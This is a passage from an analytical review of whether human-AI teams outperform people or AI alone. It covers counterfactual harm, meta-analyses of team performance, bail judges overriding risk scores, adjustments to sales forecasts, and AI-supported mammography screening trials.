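The 94.9% is therefore a poor baseline for a service that patients use at home. No such service receives a full description written by doctors, so nobody can choose to run the AI alone in that form. The figure does show how much accuracy better questions and clearer answers might recover. The clinician trials have a milder version of the same problem, because clinicians had already collected and summarised the facts of each case.

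### When the person would have been right without the system

A team can make fewer errors than a person alone and still get cases wrong that the person would have got right. This is counterfactual harm. Using the losses defined earlier, its average size is:

H = average of max(0, l_I − l_H)

For right-or-wrong answers, H is the share of cases that the person would have got right alone and gets wrong with the system.

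We can learn little about H from separate groups. In the kidney trial, 37.2% of answers were right without AI and 57.5% were right with it. Given only these two figures, H could be anywhere from zero to 37.2%. It would be zero if the AI only ever corrected mistakes, and 37.2% if every answer that would have been right without AI became wrong with it. Based on clinicians' own first answers, wrong suggestions caused harm in about 0.4% of cases, but this estimate holds only if those answers show what the clinicians would have done without AI.

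*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies a kind of system for which harm is easier to estimate. The AI gives the person a short list of likely answers instead of a single recommendation, and the person must choose from the list. For a blurred photograph that could belong to any of 16 categories, the list might be "cat" and "dog". The person doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because they can't override it. But if the list leaves out the correct answer, a person who would have recognised it can't give it.

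To estimate the harm, Straitouri and colleagues assume that shortening a list never makes a person worse at finding the correct answer, as long as that answer stays on it. They call this counterfactual monotonicity. Someone who would have picked "cat" out of all 16 categories would also pick it out of "cat" and "dog". Harm can then happen in only one way:

harm = the person is right alone, and the list leaves out the correct answer

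Researchers can learn both facts before anyone uses the system, because they need only records of people working alone, the correct answers, and the lists the AI would have produced.

Suppose a person classifies 100 photographs alone and gets 77 right. The AI's lists leave out the correct answer for 8 of the photographs, including 5 that the person got right, so the harm is 5%. The lists include the correct answer for 20 of the 23 photographs the person got wrong, so choosing from a short list could still improve their overall score. If it helps them get 12 of those 20 right, their total will be 77 − 5 + 12 = 84.

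The assumption may be false for some people, because seeing only "cat" and "dog" might make them doubt an answer they would otherwise have given without hesitation. No experiment can check this directly, because a person can classify a photograph for the first time under only one arrangement.

Straitouri and colleagues therefore also consider the weaker assumption that people are, on average, at least as likely to be right with a shorter list that contains the correct answer. Experiments can check this assumption. Some people may do worse with the shorter list, but at least as many must do better. Only people who were wrong alone can do better, so the extra harm can't exceed the number of such people. In the example, the extra harm is at most 20, and the total harm is between 5% and 25%. Straitouri and colleagues report that this range is often wide in real data too.

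The length of the lists controls the trade-off between harm and accuracy. A list of all 16 categories causes no harm but gives no help, while a list of one category forces the person to copy the AI. Under the stronger assumption, an organisation can set a limit on harm and find list lengths that keep harm within it. A length is acceptable if (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the limit, where k is the number of the n past cases that would have involved harm. With 199 past cases and a limit of 5%, at most 9 may involve harm. The extra 1 allows for the uncertainty of a small sample. The rule guarantees that harm stays within the limit on average over many samples, not in every sample.

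Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the distorted photographs that Steyvers and colleagues had used. Their data included 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who chose from such lists. At the noise level they focused on, people alone answered correctly about 77% of the time. Every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm. The most accurate settings caused harm in more than 1% of cases, so an organisation with a 1% limit would have to accept lower accuracy.

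A team can do well on the complementarity effect and badly on counterfactual harm, or the reverse, because the two measures use different baselines. In the earlier example with 25 instances, the team made 9 errors, 4 fewer than the better member, yet it got at least 5 cases wrong that the person had right. A hospital that tolerated no counterfactual harm would have to reject this team and keep a clinician who makes 15 errors. In the kidney trial, wrong suggestions did very little harm, but the team was 20 points less accurate than the AI.

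A limit on harm is easiest to defend when the people affected could reasonably expect the decision a person would have made alone. If it is the only criterion, it favors existing practice too much, because it counts every patient the system fails without also counting those the system saves.

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) explain why managers may still give this harm extra weight. They imagine a clinic that uses AI to read scans. For every 1,000 patients, the AI leads clinicians to find 25 cancers they would have missed and to miss 10 they would have found. It also prevents 90 false alarms and causes 70. After putting values on these outcomes, they calculate that the AI raises the average value per patient from 0.18 to 0.40.

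The clinic calculates a different value because missed cancers often lead to a review but correct diagnoses rarely do. A review may conclude that the clinician would have found the cancer without the AI. Lehner and Yeo assume that clinics discover 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those found because of it, and that each discovered miss greatly reduces the value to the clinic. The value of working with the AI then falls to 0.15 for the clinic, below the 0.18 for working without it, so a manager would reject a system that helps patients.

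If the clinic also identified 80% of the cancers found because of the AI, the same calculation would give about 0.25, and using the system would be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but reviewing a sample of correct diagnoses as well as the mistakes is practical and could change the decision.

### What a comparison of designs needs

An experiment meant to guide a choice should include every option the organisation could adopt. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that in medicine the question that matters is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, and that comparing the AI with physicians provides little evidence about clinical use. But the AI's own score is worth recording even where a physician has to make the decision. Without that score, the kidney trial would have looked like a complete success, and nobody would have known to ask why clinicians rejected so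 many correct suggestions.

The people working alone should have the tools they normally use. Without them, the trial measures the value of having any help at all. The AI alone should get the information it would get in practice. An organisation that already has software should compare the new system with people using that software, as in the inventory game.

Researchers who record the AI's answers in the group that works alone, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, can test some arrangements without recruiting more people. They can calculate how well the person and the AI would have done if their answers had been averaged, or if a rule had given some cases to the person and the rest to the AI, and compare the result with that of the group that sees the AI's advice.

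To also test whether it matters when people see the AI's answer, researchers need three groups: one that works without AI, one that answers before seeing the AI's answer and can then revise, and one that sees the AI's answer immediately. Comparing the second group's first and final answers shows which right answers people abandon, and comparing those first answers with the answers of the group without AI shows whether they are typical.

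How an interface presents the same advice can matter as much as whether people get it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares groups of physicians who saw a language model's advice in different formats, and reports that the format had a large effect. A plain answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. A result for one format therefore doesn't necessarily apply to physicians who see AI advice in another.

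All groups should decide the same cases, and there should be many cases because results can differ from one to the next. In the inventory game, the average individual effect was positive for two products and negative for the third. The trials described here used between three and forty cases. The cases should also be as difficult as those in ordinary use, and the AI should be wrong as often, because both affect how much a person can add.

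Detecting small differences between arrangements requires large groups. Goh and colleagues calculated that 50 physicians would be enough to detect a difference of 8 points. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 3 points, like the one between the two orders in Everett and colleagues' trial, would take about seven times as many. A trial that finds no significant difference between two designs may have been too small to detect one.

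Researchers should use the same measure of loss for every group, and the measure should suit the decision. Counting an answer as right if the correct diagnosis is among the top three makes sense when the next step is to order tests, but not when it is treatment. In the simulated consultations, the AI's benefit was statistically significant for the top three diagnoses but not for the first one alone. If the measure weights mistakes by the harm they do, researchers should choose the weights before they see the results.

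The comparison should also include time. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions about written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. A clinic planning long-term treatment might accept the delay, but a crowded emergency department might help more patients by spending those two minutes on the next patient.

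## What the pooled experiments show

Experiments measure performance in different units, so researchers convert each result to Hedges' g to compare them. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores and corrected for small samples. A meta-analysis then averages these effects, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the team scores 5 points less than the better member, g is −0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

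### Experiments up to mid-2023

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments that tested the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Positive numbers in the table mean the team did better.

| Experiments | Number of effects | Team against better member | Team against person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
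| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

Decision tasks include numerical estimates as well as choices, while creation tasks are open-ended, such as writing a summary. The 0.19 gain on creation tasks was not statistically significant, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence did not significantly change either comparison.

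Teams scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone on average, although this difference was not significant. The overall loss comes from comparing teams with the better member, which is not the same in every experiment, so a team can beat each member on average and still lose to the better one. Suppose the AI scores 80 and the person 60 on one task, the scores are reversed on another, and the team scores 75 on both. Each member averages 70 and the team 75, but the better member averages 80.

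The gain over people alone was also larger when the same people worked with and without the AI (0.74) than when separate groups did (0.52). This fits the concern that people try less hard on a first answer when they know help is coming, but the two types of experiment may also have differed in other ways.

### An update for generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on generative AI only. AI agents search for papers, read them, extract the results and rerun the analysis as new papers appear. The run of October 26, 2026 covered 420 papers and 1,955 effects. (Counts on the project's website will change as the agents add papers.)

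| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 (370 effects) | +0.53 (1,955 effects) |
| Team against better member | −0.23 (370 effects) | −0.35 (171 effects) |

Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, from 54 of 451 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. For the other 91% of effects, readers can't tell whether the AI would have done better without the person. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues couldn't show how common this omission is, because it excluded every paper without an AI-alone score. The 54 experiments may also be unusual, for example if researchers are more likely to test an AI alone on tasks it can easily complete without help.

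The update included only peer-reviewed papers in English that reported an original experiment in which people worked with generative AI. Each paper had to measure both the team and people alone, and give enough statistics to calculate the effect size g. These rules exclude mock-ups of AI with planned mistakes, which the 2024 analysis allowed. They also exclude preprints, so results for the newest models arrive late.

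The agents, which used OpenAI models, started from 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and accepted 420 after looking for the full text. A model from Anthropic checked 30 random papers at each stage. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of the abstracts and 83% of the full papers, and it found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as high reliability, but the agreement figures are weak evidence. The agents rejected about 83% of the full papers, so an auditor that rejected everything would have agreed with them about as often as this one did. The five or so disagreements arose because the auditor couldn't open the paper, so they don't show that the agents were wrong. The check on the extracted data is more reassuring, although finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up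 to about 10% of all papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, and call for larger, independent audits.

Both analyses may overestimate the gain over people alone. Smaller experiments showed larger gains, which can happen when researchers don't publish small experiments with disappointing results. Neither analysis found a significant pattern of this kind when comparing the joint decision with the better of the human and the AI alone.

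### What the two analyses agree on

The main result held in an almost entirely new set of experiments with a different kind of AI. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the human and the AI alone.

The larger loss in 2026 is weak evidence that teams have got worse. The 95% intervals overlap widely (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024 and −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), and the 2026 loss falls to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. But the update also doesn't support the progress suggested by the 2024 analysis, in which the effect against the better member rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. If that trend had continued with generative AI, the 2026 average would be positive.

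It is harder to compare the two analyses' findings about which features of an experiment matter, because Vaccaro and colleagues reported tests of each feature against both baselines in 2024, while most of the significant results they describe in 2026 concern the gain over people alone.

| Feature | Significant in 2024? | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is stronger alone | Yes, against both baselines | Larger gain over people alone when the AI is stronger |
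| Decision or creation task | Yes, against the better member only | AI's lead over people is larger on decision tasks |
| AI gives an explanation | No | Larger gain over people alone |
| Work divided between person and AI | No (only 4 effects) | Better results against both baselines |
| Participants are crowdworkers | No | Smaller gain over people alone |

The finding on explanations is therefore consistent with the earlier view that explanations don't produce complementary team performance. An explanation could help people accept more of the AI's correct answers, so that they score higher than they would alone but still lower than the AI.

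The finding on division of labour is more relevant to choosing a design, because it also covers the comparison with the better member. But the overall average is −0.35, so teams that divide the work could do better than other teams and still do worse than their better member. The p-value for this comparison was 0.031, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of features they tested, so the result could easily be due to chance. They call these analyses exploratory and note that experiments with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways.

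The three experiments in the 2024 analysis that divided the work between people and an AI show how much the way it is divided matters. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on features of a patient's case, and the AI then made the assessment. Its accuracy was 93%, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for therapists alone. In another, an AI classified the images for which its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and left the rest to people. Together they scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, an AI drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote from scratch.

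### Why it matters who is stronger alone

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. But part of the pattern would appear even if people behaved the same way with every AI, because a stronger AI raises the baseline that the joint decision has to beat.

Suppose help from any AI raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 80%. If the AI alone scores 60%, the team beats its better member by 10 points. If the AI alone scores 90%, the team falls 10 points short. The relative ability of the person and the AI would then perfectly predict which teams beat their better member, even though the person benefits equally from every AI.

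The pooled results partly fit this description. People gained from working with the AI whether they or the AI were stronger, but they gained more when the AI was stronger (0.74 against 0.40). Some of this difference may be due to chance, because when people happen to score badly alone, both the AI's relative strength and the team's gain look larger. Noise in the solo scores also tends to inflate the better member's score, which somewhat exaggerates the team's losses against that member.

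Fixed habits can produce the same pattern in right-or-wrong decisions. With the habits recorded in *Beyond AI advice*, a team does better than a person who is stronger than the AI if the AI is right in about 37% to 50% of their disagreements, but it does worse than the AI alone if the AI is right in more than about 55% of them.

But people's behaviour must also play a part, because a weaker AI does not automatically improve their decisions. The same habits would make people's decisions worse if the AI were right in fewer than 37% of disagreements, and so would following any weaker AI at random. The average gain of 0.46 therefore means that people often followed the weaker AI when it was right and they were wrong.

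The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed contain evidence for both explanations. The AI was stronger than unaided clinicians in all four studies where the team failed to beat it. In the other three, clinicians were right in more than half of their disagreements with the AI.

In two of the endoscopy studies, one on ulcerative colitis and one on inflammatory lesions, clinicians kept about three-quarters of their own answers. The answers they kept were right more often than a random selection would have been, by 4 percentage points in the colitis study and 6 in the lesion study. Clinicians were therefore no better at choosing which answers to keep in the colitis study, but the team beat both the clinicians and the AI only in that study. This was because clinicians were right in 55% of the disagreements about colitis and 43% of those about lesions.

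In the two remaining successes, on spinal X-rays and colorectal endoscopy, clinicians chose well which answers to keep. The answers they kept were right more often than a random selection, by 31 percentage points for the X-rays and 21 for endoscopy, compared with at most 9 in the other five studies. But they also kept fewer answers, which left more room for a good selection.

### Whether average losses are a reason not to combine

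The experiments differ so much that the average loss is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. In the 2024 analysis, chance differences between participants explain only about 2% of the variation in results against the better member. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the average loss. If they are roughly normally distributed, about 42% of them are positive, meaning the team beat its better member. The share among individual results was similar, with 140 of 315 effects for accuracy on decision tasks (44%) positive.

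Knowing whether the person or the AI is stronger helps predict whether the team will beat both, but the prediction remains uncertain. The same calculation suggests that teams truly beat the better member in about 32% of cases where the AI is stronger and 71% of cases where the person is.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that averaging very different studies produces a "meaningless mean". This is a fair objection to treating −0.23 as a forecast for a new task, since that number averages results from tasks as different as judging bird photographs and house prices. The objection matters less for the finding that teams often beat people without beating the AI, because readers can check that in single experiments.

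The overall average also depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was stronger in 67% of the 2024 effects. The average effect was −0.54 when the AI was stronger and +0.46 when the human was, so the overall average would have been positive if the AI had been stronger in fewer than about 46% of them. An organisation knows or can find out whether the human or the AI is stronger on its own task, so it has no reason to use the overall average.

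In most of the experiments, an AI gave advice and a person decided. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), describes the 2024 experiments in more detail. All 370 effects came from laboratory or online settings, and 332 came from studies with a single session. In 283 of the 370, the AI proposed one specific answer. Participants typically decided 30 cases and never learned whether they had been right.

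People who never see the correct answers have little chance to learn which cases the AI gets wrong. Berger and colleagues therefore compared the 10 studies that showed participants the correct answers with the 64 that did not.

| Experiments | Effect against better member (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Feedback | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
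| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers. That is plausible, but the positive figures are not clearly above zero, and the last row is based on only 24 effects. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Many of the effects with feedback come from the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who deliberately used an AI about as accurate as the participants. That similar accuracy alone makes it easier for the joint decision to beat both. The results kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each feature in the 2024 analysis, one at a time.

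If the conclusion is right, it applies best to work where people quickly learn whether their decisions were correct. A radiologist, by contrast, may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer. Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) notes that how far the findings apply to generative AI is also an open question.

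Another objection, raised by a reviewer of an early version of the 2024 paper, is that average performance misses the value of having people catch rare, serious errors (*Nature Human Behaviour*, *Peer Review Information*). The reviewer added that researchers tend to study tasks on which AI does well, so teams will rarely beat it on average as the technology improves, but that this would not make human supervision pointless.

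This is a good reason not to remove people on the basis of average accuracy alone, but it is not evidence that they catch the rare errors. The experiments could hardly have shown whether they do. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases, a set of 30 cases has about a 3% chance of containing one. To test whether supervision works, researchers would have to add such cases deliberately, then count how many of the errors people catch and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones.

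### Redesigning how people and AI work together

Neither meta-analysis team concludes that organisations should stop combining people and AI. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone calls this the wrong lesson and argues that organisations need to redesign the whole process of working together, which matters more than dividing up the existing subtasks. A furniture maker, for example, should consider automating the movement of finished wardrobes across the factory as well as their assembly. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* recommends judging the team's performance instead of the model's, and designing the review process as carefully as the technology.

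Most experiments tested only setups in which an AI advised a person who then decided, so the pooled evidence doesn't rule out Malone's view. But the view has little direct support, because the findings on division of labour are exploratory and one of the three early examples did worse than people alone. It is also hard to refute, since anyone can blame a failed combination on a badly designed process.

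A company can test its own redesign with the kind of randomised experiment Michelle Vaccaro recommends, which compares people alone, AI alone and the two together.

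## Trials and records from systems in use

A court or hospital that already uses an AI can rarely compare the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Once staff see the AI's answer, nobody records what they would have decided without it. The AI seldom decides alone, often because the law requires a person to make the decision. The decision can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome needed to evaluate it. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the defendant can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether detention was necessary.

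Researchers call this last difficulty the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or commit a crime. Those 12 releases were mistakes. But any number of the 20 detained defendants might have behaved well if released, so the judge's error rate could be anywhere from 12% to 32%. An algorithm that would have released some of those 20 is just as hard to score.

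### What a randomised recommendation can reveal

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for cases where a person must decide and researchers can randomise only whether that person sees the AI's recommendation. The researchers applied it to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either releases the defendant on a signature or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the defendant's risk from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers calculated a recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half of cases.

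They count cash bail as correct if the defendant would have misbehaved after release on a signature, and as unnecessary otherwise. The trial can't show how often bail was unnecessary, but it can show whether the PSA changed that number. Because assignment was random, both groups should contain the same share of defendants who would behave well. If the judge releases more of them in one group, fewer of them must have faced cash bail. Here is an invented example:

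| Per 1,000 defendants | Without PSA | With PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, then misbehaved | 140 | 150 | +10 |
| Released, behaved well | 560 | 580 | +20 |
| Cash bail, would have misbehaved | unknown | unknown | −10 |
| Cash bail, unnecessary | unknown | unknown | −20 |

With the PSA, the judge makes 10 more mistaken releases and imposes 20 fewer unnecessary bails per 1,000 cases, a net reduction of 10 errors, although the total number of errors is unknown in both groups. If an unnecessary bail counts ℓ times as much as a mistaken release, the change in loss is 10 − 20ℓ, so the PSA helps when ℓ is above 0.5.

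The method needs the following assumptions:

- Chance decides who gets a recommendation, at least among cases with the same recorded facts, and every kind of case can fall into either group.
- The recommendation affects the defendant only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and that changed how they behaved.
- A recommendation in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another.

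The last assumption is the least secure, because the same judge decided cases in both groups and could have learned from the PSA how to weigh certain facts. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make the assumption more plausible, but the judge could still have learned this way. Learning would make decisions in the two groups more alike and hide some of the PSA's effect, good or bad.

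No group had the PSA decide alone, but its recommendation is known for every case. Where it agreed with the judge, both have the same loss. Where it recommended bail and the judge released the defendant, the outcome shows which was right. The only cases that leave the comparison unresolved are those where the judge required bail and the PSA recommended release, which were 7.4% of the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. Each of these could count for or against the PSA, so the difference in error rates between the PSA and the judge is known only to within a range of about 15 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow the range with the other group's data and the defendants' characteristics.

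In a trial of 1,891 cases, seeing the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The recommendation had some influence, since the judge disagreed with it in about 30% of cases without seeing it and 25% after seeing it.

Following the PSA alone would have led to significantly more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did and, for violent crime, more errors in total. This is unsurprising because the PSA recommended bail in 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%, while only 5% of defendants went on to commit a new violent offence. If unnecessary bail and a violent crime count equally, releasing everyone would probably have scored better than either the PSA or the judge, so an unweighted error rate is a poor loss function for this decision.

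Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore also vary the weight of an unnecessary bail relative to a mistaken release. For violent crime, the judge is clearly better than the PSA if that weight is at least 0.35. For missed court dates, it must be at least 1.63. This conflicts with their introduction, where they report that the PSA made significantly more errors on missed court dates when both mistakes count equally. The PSA was not clearly better at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

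The data are interim and come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analysed an earlier version of the same data, describes the trial as the first to randomise risk scores for real judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in courts and similarly conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Most of the tools are old statistical formulas, and the reviewers found only one court or parole system using modern machine learning. This research therefore provides little evidence about how judges would respond to a current AI.

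### Judges who override a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of those to detain, and 18% overall.

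A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more people, or because they disagree about who is risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees similar defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

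They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, without increasing the number of releases. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

These shares depend on the estimates for detained defendants. Assuming that all of those defendants would have behaved well, or all badly, gives bounds of 0% and 98% on the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm. But the results were similar across several ways of extending the trend and different definitions of misconduct.

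The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants with similar records. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address and too little on warnings from pretrial officers, such as a report of a threat to a witness. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct.

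A court can't simply let only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify that group reliably. It could try adding the useful information to the algorithm or training judges to use it.

In Wisconsin the judge did better than the algorithm, while in this city most judges did worse. The two studies involved different tools and judges, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored the PSA at its own threshold, which was stricter than the judge's, whereas Angelova and colleagues gave the algorithm the same release rate as each judge. An algorithm can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still do worse in the first comparison because its threshold is too strict. A court can change the threshold without changing the algorithm, so it should look at both comparisons before deciding how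 much discretion judges should have.

Angelova and colleagues also describe earlier records from other fields. In hiring, managers who more often overrode an algorithm's recommendations ended up with worse hires. In medicine, most departures from a guideline for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

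Sales forecasts mostly avoid the problem of missing outcomes. A company learns how much it sold regardless of what it forecast, and its software stores the original forecast.

For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. Forecasting software projected past sales forward with simple statistical methods, and planners adjusted the result for events such as promotions. On average, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate in three of the four companies. An earlier working paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales.

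| Adjustment | Forecasts | Software's error | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Planners did well when they lowered a forecast and badly when they raised one. Across all the manufacturers' adjustments, the error fell by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, say that a ban on raising forecasts would have increased this gain to more than 20 points, but that figure is the average gain on the lowered forecasts only. Averaged over all the forecasts that planners adjusted, the gain would be about 9 points, still more than double the actual gain.

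Averaging percentage errors makes raising forecasts look worse than it was, because a few large overestimates can dominate the average. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is off by 200%, but even a forecast of zero is off by only 100%. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so the typical upward adjustment helped a little.

Large adjustments helped more than small ones. At the manufacturers, larger-than-median reductions were in the right direction 79% of the time, compared with 63% for smaller ones. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because planners risk a large change only when they have reliable news of a coming event, while many small changes are responses to random movements in the sales graph. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because they inferred the quality of the planners' information from the size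 of the adjustment. They attribute the poor upward adjustments to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

The retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is more than the most likely sales. Some of their overrides therefore looked like mistakes because the researchers judged them as sales forecasts. Angelova and colleagues had less of this problem because the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

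Later data are no more encouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias made them more accurate, so a company may be able to use a formula to remove some of its planners' optimism while keeping their knowledge.

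### Radiologists reading mammograms

The largest trial of an AI in medical use is MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other, an AI first scored each mammogram, then one radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the AI's findings to help them.

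Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. Using AI also cut the number of readings by 44%.

Each percentage is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found either then or in the following two years. The underlying numbers are in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

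| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared over the next two years. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers may also have been slow-growing ones that would have appeared later or never caused harm. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial measured neither unnecessary diagnoses nor deaths from breast cancer, so the benefit to patients could be smaller than the rise in detection suggests.

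MASAI shows augmentation, because radiologists with AI did better than those without it. It can't show complementary team performance, because no group had the AI decide alone. The results don't reveal whether the AI alone would have found 85% of cancers with no more false alarms, in which case the radiologists made the result worse, or 70%, in which case the combination beat both. They also don't show whether the gain came from sending the riskiest mammograms to two readers or from the help the AI gave each reader.

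"Radiologists alone" can also mean one reader or two. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 Danish mammograms, reports that the first reader found 63.7% of cancers and two readers together found 73.9%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The gain in MASAI may therefore not carry over to a clinic that uses only one reader.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did score the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports the trial's results relative to two radiologists. The AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers (95% interval 0.93 to 1.04), and one radiologist plus the AI found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). This is the closest any of these trials comes to complementary team performance, but the lead over two radiologists is small and might be due to chance. A system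 can also find more cancers just by calling back more women, so a full comparison must include false alarms.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not see the AI's results when they read the mammograms. Mammograms that the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting, so "AI alone" probably included a human check before anyone called a woman back. The result therefore supports independent readings followed by discussion, but is little evidence about how radiologists perform when they see the AI's answer first.

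Missing outcomes also affect studies that run an AI on old mammograms. The Danish study counted a woman as having cancer if a tissue sample confirmed it within 24 months, which favours the radiologists. If both radiologists missed a small tumour, nobody took a sample at the time. If the AI flags that tumour and it appears after three years, the AI's correct answer counts as a false alarm. If a radiologist had flagged the same tumour, a sample would have confirmed it.

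### Comparing field results with the laboratory

Most of the field evidence lacks at least one of the three losses needed to calculate the complementarity effect.

| Evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin bail trial | Only relative to person with AI | Range only | Only relative to person alone |
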